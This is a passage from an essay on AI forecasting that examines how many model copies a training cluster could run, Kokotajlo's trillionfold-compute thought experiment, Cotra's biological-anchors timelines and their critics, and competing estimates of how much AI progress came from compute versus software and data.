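Sandberg assumed that a project short of hardware would need its whole computer to run a single mind. AI has not developed that way, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A project with barely enough hardware to train a model will therefore have enough to run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

A rough calculation gives the number. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and running the model takes about 2. If developers train a model with N parameters on D tokens in T seconds, their computers perform 6ND/T FLOP/s. The same computers can then produce

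(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T tokens per second.

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. If training takes, in round figures, 15 trillion tokens and 100 days, the same cluster can generate 5.2 million tokens per second. If a copy needs ten tokens per second to think as fast as a person, the cluster can run about 520,000 copies. The real number would probably be several times lower, because chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training.

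Published forecasts give similar numbers. In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in March 2027. The forecasters rate them as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will use only 5–10% of its computing power to run its AI researchers, so it could run ten to twenty times as many if it did nothing else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 of "millions of automated researchers", in a passage that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote at the start of a talk on automated research.

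For older models the overhang is much larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. He expected a Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If a model were trained on 15 trillion tokens with as much computing power as GPT-4, the 2025 data centre could run about 35 million copies of it. So if someone found a way to get human-level work out of a model that small, the takeoff could be as sudden as Sandberg feared.

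All these counts depend on how much a copy has to compute for each piece of work. Since 2024, developers have improved their models' answers by letting them reason at length before answering or make many attempts. If human-level work takes 100 times as many tokens as the calculation assumed, 520,000 copies become 5,200. If it takes 10,000 times as many, only 52 are left, and the first human-level AI will be rare and expensive.

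Running human-level AI might not stay expensive for long. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) explain in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* that developers can trade computation for training against computation for running, because a model with more training can give equally good answers with less computation. Their example starts with 10^26 FLOP for each. Doubling only the amount for running gives twice as many copies and twice the output. Doubling both gives four times the output, because each copy also needs less computation to run. A company that could run only a few dozen human-level AIs would have a strong reason to train a more efficient version next.

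AI companies are also already using their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, all of it rented from other companies. *AI 2027* forecasts that the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments and 20% for generating training data. A company can divert those machines to running more copies of its AI, so they count as an overhang by AI Impacts' definition. But, as Hanson argued in 2008, it would have to give up whatever else the machines were doing, and that would include some experiments the copies needed for their research.

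## What could far more compute do with known algorithms?

Spare hardware is useful only with a program that can turn it into intelligence. In one sense, researchers have had such a program since 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. The definition fits on one line, and by Hutter's measure no agent is more intelligent, but AIXI needs unlimited compute (computing power).

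### The limiting case

At each step AIXI takes in an observation and a number, its reward, and then chooses an action. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. A program q that is L(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff had proposed this way of favouring simple explanations in the 1960s. AIXI then scores every possible plan:

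value of a plan = sum over all q of 2^(−L(q)) × (total reward the plan earns if q is the world).

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, then chooses a new plan when the next observation arrives. A plan covers what to do after anything that might happen, so AIXI learns, explores and looks ahead without anyone programming those abilities separately.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify those. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2^l steps for every decision. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a trillion times more compute would let it consider programs only 40 bits (five bytes) longer. By comparison, Yudkowsky had guessed that the genome uses about 5 megabytes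 to specify a brain.

Results about unlimited compute tell us almost nothing about real machines. AIXI shows that intelligence does not require anything beyond computation, but any amount of compute that people could ever buy is negligible next to what it needs. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point about Go, in a passage that appears on a wiki page headed *Moore's Law*. A program could play by searching every possible continuation, so anyone who works out how to play well is finding a way to use less compute for something already possible. That reduction can be by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

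When compute is huge but finite, developers need a way to find good programs without trying them all. Modern AI developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. They also need enough data or simulated experience for the network to learn from. To predict what a given amount of compute would achieve, they need measurements of how performance improves with scale. By 2020, they had gradient descent and some of the data and measurements they needed.

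### A trillion times more

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later co-wrote AI 2027, asked what those methods could have done if all computers had become 10^12 times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In this scenario, their makers would have had about 10^35. Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2020, somebody would have built transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

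Kokotajlo proposed five projects. One, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, which would make it roughly the size of a human brain. It would train on the 30,000 games in the Steam online store and use about a tenth of the budget. Another starts with GPT-7, an imaginary successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters and as many data points. He would arrange calls to GPT-7 into "bureaucracies", in which some calls break a problem into parts and others solve or check the parts. He would run 50,000 of these bureaucracies, keep the ones that did best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

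Crystal Nights would evolve creatures in a simulated world until they become intelligent. This is close to what Leitl wanted to do in 2000, but on a planetary scale. By one estimate, repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, a million times the budget. Kokotajlo thought designers might reduce this by a factor of a million by starting from large-brained land animals, lowering the amount of food big brains need, and scattering puzzles that dispense food around the simulated world. Skunkworks would have computers generate engineering designs and test them in very detailed simulations, though he wasn't sure this would make much difference.

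The last project, Neuromorph, simulates a brain from a scan and fills in the missing details at random. A detailed model of a neuron costs about 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a brain costs about 10^17. One simulated year then takes

10^17 FLOP/s × (3 × 10^7) seconds = 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which Kokotajlo rounded up to 10^25. The budget therefore covers ten billion such years, enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

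He put the probability of transformative AI in this world at 90%. Going only by his own reasoning, he would have said 99%, but he lowered it out of respect for people who disagreed.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if Neuromorph would work, nobody had done it for a worm. The same search over 302 neurons, with 100 generations of 100 worms living for a day each, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or $3 at the prices of the time. Kokotajlo answered that a worm's neurons may be more specialised than ours, and so harder to model individually. Shah replied that even if they were a hundred times harder to model, the search would cost only $300. His underlying objection was that the plan leaves out many details, such as how the neurons connect at the start and how signals enter the network. He expected some of these to be very difficult, and thought researchers would find out which only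 by trying.

Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five, though he still gave it better than even odds. That looks too high. The whole-brain simulation by Feng and colleagues also generated its synapses at random, and so far it has produced patterns of firing and no behaviour. (Nobody has run a search over billions of variations of it, to be fair.)

The projects based on existing systems are harder to dismiss, but they have gaps too. The imagined gift of compute includes no extra data. A comment under Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) cites an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-7 would need. Video and sound would help, but might not help enough. The shortage matters less for OmegaStar, because games produce their own data. Another commenter noticed that Kokotajlo's compute allowance for the bureaucracies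 covers only one token per call. If a call takes a thousand tokens, the compute runs out after 50 generations.

After talking to more sceptics, Kokotajlo later estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that the gains from scale would level off within the first millionfold increase.

### Biological anchors

Kokotajlo chose 10^35 because it was roughly the median in a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. On AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of twenty-five. She posted the report as a *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

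Moravec and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Cotra wanted to estimate the computation needed to produce one, so she used as anchors biological quantities that might correspond to training. The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, and partly because training AlphaStar had already used a tenth of the unadjusted figure without having a transformative effect.

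At the other extreme is all of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 10^4 FLOP/s, and that this went on for a billion years:

10^21 × 10^4 × (3 × 10^16) seconds = 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

Three anchors in between start from a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The compute needed to train it depends on the number of examples it needs and on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A second is enough when the task is predicting the next word, but it might take years when the task is running a company. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons and about as much computation per second as a brain, but only as many parameters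 as the human genome has bytes.

The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary. The weights, which express how much Cotra believed each anchor, come from a table in Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Epoch AI has the short and long horizons the other way round. The dates are a rough calculation, explained underneath.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Rough date |
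|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% | 2037 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2045 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% | 2056 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2072 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

To get from FLOP to years, she assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, that better software halves the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country. While all three trends last, a project's effective compute (its physical compute multiplied by the gain from software since 2020) grows by a factor of

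2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 2^1.3, or about 2.5 a year.

The dates in the table assume that the largest project of 2025 spends $1 billion and that spending is capped at $250 billion. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. By 2025 a dollar buys four times as much and software is four times as efficient, so the project has the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 24 doublings away. Spending reaches the cap in 2041, effective compute then grows more slowly, and the project reaches the anchor in about 2045.

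The full model adds wide uncertainty around each anchor. It gives an 8% chance that a project could afford transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when a lack of something else, such as data, might hold developers up, and too low for the distant future, when developers might have found a completely different way to build transformative AI.

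Kokotajlo disagrees with her. He calculates that someone who puts the chance of success with 10^35 FLOP at 80% instead of 50% should move the median about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

Cotra herself moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, for other reasons. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that she now gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Most importantly, she had earlier pictured a model able to do nearly all scientific work, but now thought that a model that automated most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to the first kind. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, which require much less training compute. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

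Hobbhahn's versions of the model have medians of about 2032, 2036 and 2041. They assume that an AI model needs somewhat less computation per second than a brain, whereas Cotra assumed it needs ten times as much as a brain. They also give very little weight to the genome and evolution.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought this whole approach was a mistake, whatever numbers people used. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details.

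Yudkowsky also applied the method to the past. If better software halves the compute needed every two or three years, software became around 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players in 2016. Yudkowsky found this absurd. He expected whoever builds AI to do it by a route that Cotra's model doesn't describe, rather than by her route with steadily less compute.

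The Go example is his best argument. Alexander answers that insight is only efficiency. This keeps the principle but gives up the steady rate of progress, because searching every line of play would take vastly more than 16 times the compute. Cotra had allowed for occasional breakthroughs like this, separately from ordinary progress, but nobody knows how to graph them.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds. Karnofsky (2021) argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Cotra had not made. He saw the anchors as a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive, because once developers can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably build it, either that way or by a cheaper method. A new method would bring the date forward, so it would not refute the bound. Karnofsky made the same case in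 *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

He replied to the 20-watt analogy that he would be interested in power if AI systematically improved as it used more, and if machines had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought compute did have properties like these. This is a fair answer. It gives a reason to measure progress in compute, though not much reason to think that a brain's worth of compute is the amount that matters.

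Cotra's largest figure may be too low to serve as an upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the computation, possibly enormous, needed to simulate the environments in which animals evolved. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work at all. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", or about what people might then have expected of GPT-4.

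On a smaller point, Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's forecast matched Charles Platt's half-joking law that every AI forecast falls thirty years after it is made. Karnofsky didn't think past forecasts fitted the law very well. He added that "a few decades" had been a pretty good guess for the last few decades, and that if AI arrived when Yudkowsky expected, Moravec's date of 2010 to 2020 would turn out to be impressively close.

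Five years later, Yudkowsky's doubt about scale looks mostly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the regularities Cotra relied on have largely held, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He may have been partly right about scaling plain GPT models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably isn't built on a much better text-predicting model than its predecessors were, and that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. But reinforcement learning modified the existing approach rather than replacing it, and it used a lot of compute.

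Astral Codex Ten also gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI well before 2050. He had reasoned that if the current methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first, but the current methods turned out to be quicker.

### How the forecast compares with today's models

Leading developers now rarely publish the compute behind their models, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten quotes Epoch AI's finding that training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 7 × 10^26 in 2026. A blog post, *the singularity* (2025), uses a faster rate of fivefold a year, taken from Epoch AI's chart, which would mean about 5 × 10^27 in 2026. As a check, the Colossus supercomputer of March 2025 would perform 6 × 10^26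 FLOP in 100 days at a third of its peak speed.

So the largest training runs probably use around 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times what a brain does in 32 years, and still below every one of Cotra's medians. But her anchors assume the software of 2020, and software has improved much faster than she expected, by about 3.0 times a year instead of 1.3. Six years at that rate make today's compute worth about 700 times more. On the slower estimate of hardware growth, the leading models of 2026 have had the equivalent of

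(7 × 10^26) × 700 = 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

This is 50 times the lifetime anchor, so that anchor has failed, unless the expected economic effects are just late. It is 1/200 of the short-horizon median and about 1/60,000 of the medium-horizon median.

The models can do more than those fractions suggest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer tasks, which have checkable answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on very large programming jobs whose results can also be checked. Twenty-seven hours is about 10^5 seconds, in the middle of Cotra's medium horizon. Developers reached it with a tiny part of the compute that her medium-horizon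 anchor calls for.

The gap probably arises because the two horizons measure different things. Cotra's is the amount of experience a network needs for each piece of feedback in training, while METR's is the length of the task it can do afterwards. A model trained mostly with feedback on short stretches of experience can apparently do long tasks, which favours Cotra's 2022 view over her 2020 one.

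It also undermines Astral Codex Ten's use of METR's results to rule out the anchor based on seconds. The essay's reason is that models already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. But that anchor is a quantity of training compute, and developers haven't reached its median yet.

Most of the error in Cotra's date came from underestimating the growth of effective compute. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, the forecasters expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase would take 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one. If the actual rate continued from 2026, developers would pass the short-horizon median in late 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2031. Cotra had said that she spent less time on software progress than on any other part of her model.

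## How much past progress came from compute, and how much from software?

The threefold yearly gain from software that made Cotra's forecast too slow is an estimate, because nobody can observe software progress directly. Researchers choose a level of performance and work out how much compute developers needed to reach it in each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites the early example of AlexNet, the best program of 2012 for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 developers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

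Effective compute combines this gain with the growth of physical compute. Suppose that each year developers use four times as much compute, and better software cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third. After one year, a new model performs as well as one built with the old software and 4 × 3 = 12 times the original compute, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. After two years it has grown 144-fold.

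To divide the credit, forecasters take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

log 12 = log 4 + log 3, or 1.079 = 0.602 + 0.477.

Compute accounts for 0.602/1.079, or 56%, of the progress, and software for the other 44%. These shares stay the same over any number of years as long as both rates hold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a two- to sixfold gain a year. Those rates imply that software accounts for between 30% and 53% of progress. In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli collected estimates of 35% and about 50% for software's share, and settled on 55%.

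These percentages are less exact than they look. Researchers assume that a model's capability, C, equals its software quality, A, times its training compute, T, so they calculate A as C/T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technology, as the growth that remains after they have counted the other inputs. A therefore includes the effect of better data, as well as any error in the estimate of how much compute a developer used.

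### The standard estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found enough information on 231 of them. The models had all tried to predict text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an old collection that language researchers have used for decades. The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

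Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues included software progress by letting parameters and tokens count for more over time, each at a constant exponential rate. They then estimated those rates along with the constants.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" tests about 90 versions of a formula for language model performance. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, which is usually rounded to threefold.

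From 2014 to 2023, the total software gain was a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, compute contributed 58% of this growth and software 42%.

A second calculation by Ho and colleagues attributed less of the progress to software. They added the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged how much each one reduced the predicted error. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and software for 5–40%. Software's share also shrank over time, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-3. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had used a similar method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and found compute and software about equally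 important.

Ho and colleagues had doubts about the 22,000-fold gain. They never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might do little for small models. They also couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

### Why the estimates disagree

Later researchers using similar methods got very different answers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much ability a model gains from compute alone, they compared small and large models from the same Llama family, which Meta trained with the same data and algorithms. Their central estimate of software progress was sixfold a year. But using only the first Llama family gave fivefold, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold, and they had no good explanation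 for the third.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of ability. It estimates that this minimum falls 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The estimate measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers can train their models on the leader's output.

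Software progress may also have been slower than estimated. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers don't choose the size of their training data at random. If those with weaker software compensate with more data, a statistical fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate that of software. Whitfill's first rough correction makes the estimated progress nine times slower, which would stretch a halving time of eight months to six years. But another estimate Whitfill made that year with two colleagues again came out at threefold.

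Some of the disagreement is about what counts as software. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that software efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found this hard to believe, since seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, and suspected double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the fraction of their speed it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to communicate more. If its engineers then get the fraction back up to 60%, they have made the software 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full value will count that gain twice.

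### Innovations that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models since about 2018. They put back older components one at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed. A newer formula for the output of its artificial neurons reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of marking each word's position by 1.44, and a better method of keeping the network's internal numbers in range by 1.87.

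The gains also overlapped. Tested one at a time, four improvements should together have cut the compute needed 3.4-fold, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they found a saving of only 1.3-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore overstates how much each part contributes.

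At this small scale, about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements they tested came to 7.9-fold. That includes the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another. They added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, better datasets, and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is

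7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 76,

which is 290 times too small.

They found most of the missing factor by training both designs at many sizes. As training compute C increased, the avoidable part of the error fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for modern transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

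The other innovation that depended on scale corrected mistaken advice about how to use extra compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of it on bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the training data should grow about as fast as the model. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the newer advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 100 at 10^26.

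For the compute budgets of 2023, they multiplied 352 for the original transformer by 3.7 for this correction and 2.6 for everything else, and got about 3,400. On a log scale, the two innovations that need scale account for 88% of that. Better data or many small innovations might fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

The total is very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude from experiments that took three days on eight V100 chips. If the gap between the two exponents is off by up to 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 (the paper's abstract gives 6,930). Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs and the total too high. It could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026)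 cites experiments in which networks that use only some of their parameters reduced compute 7- to 20-fold instead of twofold, and the savings increased with scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the steady halving every eight months is partly an illusion. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then invented nothing until 2025 but kept scaling up. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold with scale, the usual method would show tenfold software progress over those seven years, or 39% a year, although the software hadn't changed.

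The measured rate also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of a single series of increasingly large modern models grew 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but did not grow compared with ordinary transformers.

Software progress was much slower for anyone whose compute stayed the same. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 for developers at the frontier, but only a 155-fold gain for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Software halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 7 months at the frontier and about every 13 months at 10^18 FLOP, where most of the gain came from the switch to transformers. At 10^16 FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that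 Moore's law provides in ten years.

### Better data

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter. He now thought threefold a year was too low. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. The 2024 study had left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a text predictor to follow instructions or reason at length. Early reasoning models alone had brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some tests. With compute growing fivefold a year, software's share of progress is 59% under Ho's best guess and between 30% and 71% across his range.

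But Ho also found a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to explain. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. At that rate, it should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two networks' designs don't look that different. Ho thought that better training data probably accounted for most of the gain, and that innovations that need scale accounted for much of the rest. He pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

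Millidge (2025) made much of the case that algorithmic progress came from data, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge credited its training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He wrote mostly from experience and suggested checking the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

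In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs 3.7-fold. Combined, they improved it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

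That is about half the yearly growth rate in the 2024 study, and there are good reasons why it might be too low for the largest models. Patel and Han left out post-training, data that companies buy from experts, and text that other AI models generate. The split between data and design might also change with scale, because a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also doubted that efficiency was the main benefit of better designs. Large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the design work went into preventing this. A design that does this may save no compute on a small model but still be necessary for using the compute to train a large one.

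A much cheaper copy of GPT-2 shows how these sources combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
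| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of particular chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total is a measurement. The factors are Byrnes's guesses, though they agree fairly well with the experiments.

### The best models and the cheapest ones

Software accounted for most of the progress in the GPT-2 example because the level of performance stayed fixed. Compute mattered more for the best models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Software improvements shared by all developers were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, while the compute used for the top-scoring model rose almost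 5,000-fold.

The figure of 5,000 is probably too high, because it takes Llama 2 as the top model for the first year. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and had taken far more compute to train. Starting from GPT-4 would leave a much smaller increase to attribute to compute.

Their results for smaller models are more convincing. Over about two years, the main developers cut the compute needed to reach a modest score 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that a single company could release two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold, which helps explain why estimates from a handful of models vary so much. So most of the improvement in the best models came from compute, while software accounts for most of the drop in compute needed to reproduce older abilities.

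### Can anyone divide the credit?

Dividing the credit on a log scale makes sense only if compute and software multiply each other in the same way at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which they don't. Suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

so that software improvements help only while there is enough compute to take advantage of them. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, C is 10,000. Improving the software to 2,000 changes nothing. Raising compute to 1,000 makes C a million, a hundredfold gain from ten times the compute. A researcher who calculates software quality as C/T would see it rise from 100 to 1,000 and report tenfold software progress, although nobody had improved the software. Both the compute and the earlier software work were necessary, and no percentage describes how much each contributed.

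Something similar seems to have happened with the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it would have reduced the compute needed by a developer with 10^15 FLOP only a few-fold, but a developer in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute without it. Moravec's claim that AI progress tracks hardware and Yudkowsky's that it depends on insight both fit this record, but Leitl's view that the two bottlenecks were not really separate fits it better.

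Compute can also help people find the insight. An innovation that works only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, and some that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many that failed this way. Forethought argues that good ideas become easier to recognise as compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin today, so researchers could hardly have kept missing it.

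*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. But developers could still have produced half of the 36 if they had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came two generations after the V100. This is good evidence that people can find many improvements with little compute, but weaker evidence about total progress, because counting innovations gives a 17% saving the same weight as the transformer.

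The extropians' question about a fixed amount of hardware therefore has only a partial answer. Nanochat trains in three hours on eight H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so its training takes at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could have done that much arithmetic in about two years. Leaving aside memory and communication between processors, 1997 hardware running 2026 software might have been enough to train something like GPT-2. It would also have needed the training text, most of which did not exist yet.

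GPT-2 is very far from human-level AI, and measurements of past progress can't show how much more that machine could have done with better software. The estimates cover only programs that people found, mostly while building larger ones. They don't set a lower limit on the compute a mind needs, so they can't rule out Yudkowsky's belief that the right program would have run on the computers of 1998.

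## Could software improve itself ever faster on fixed hardware?

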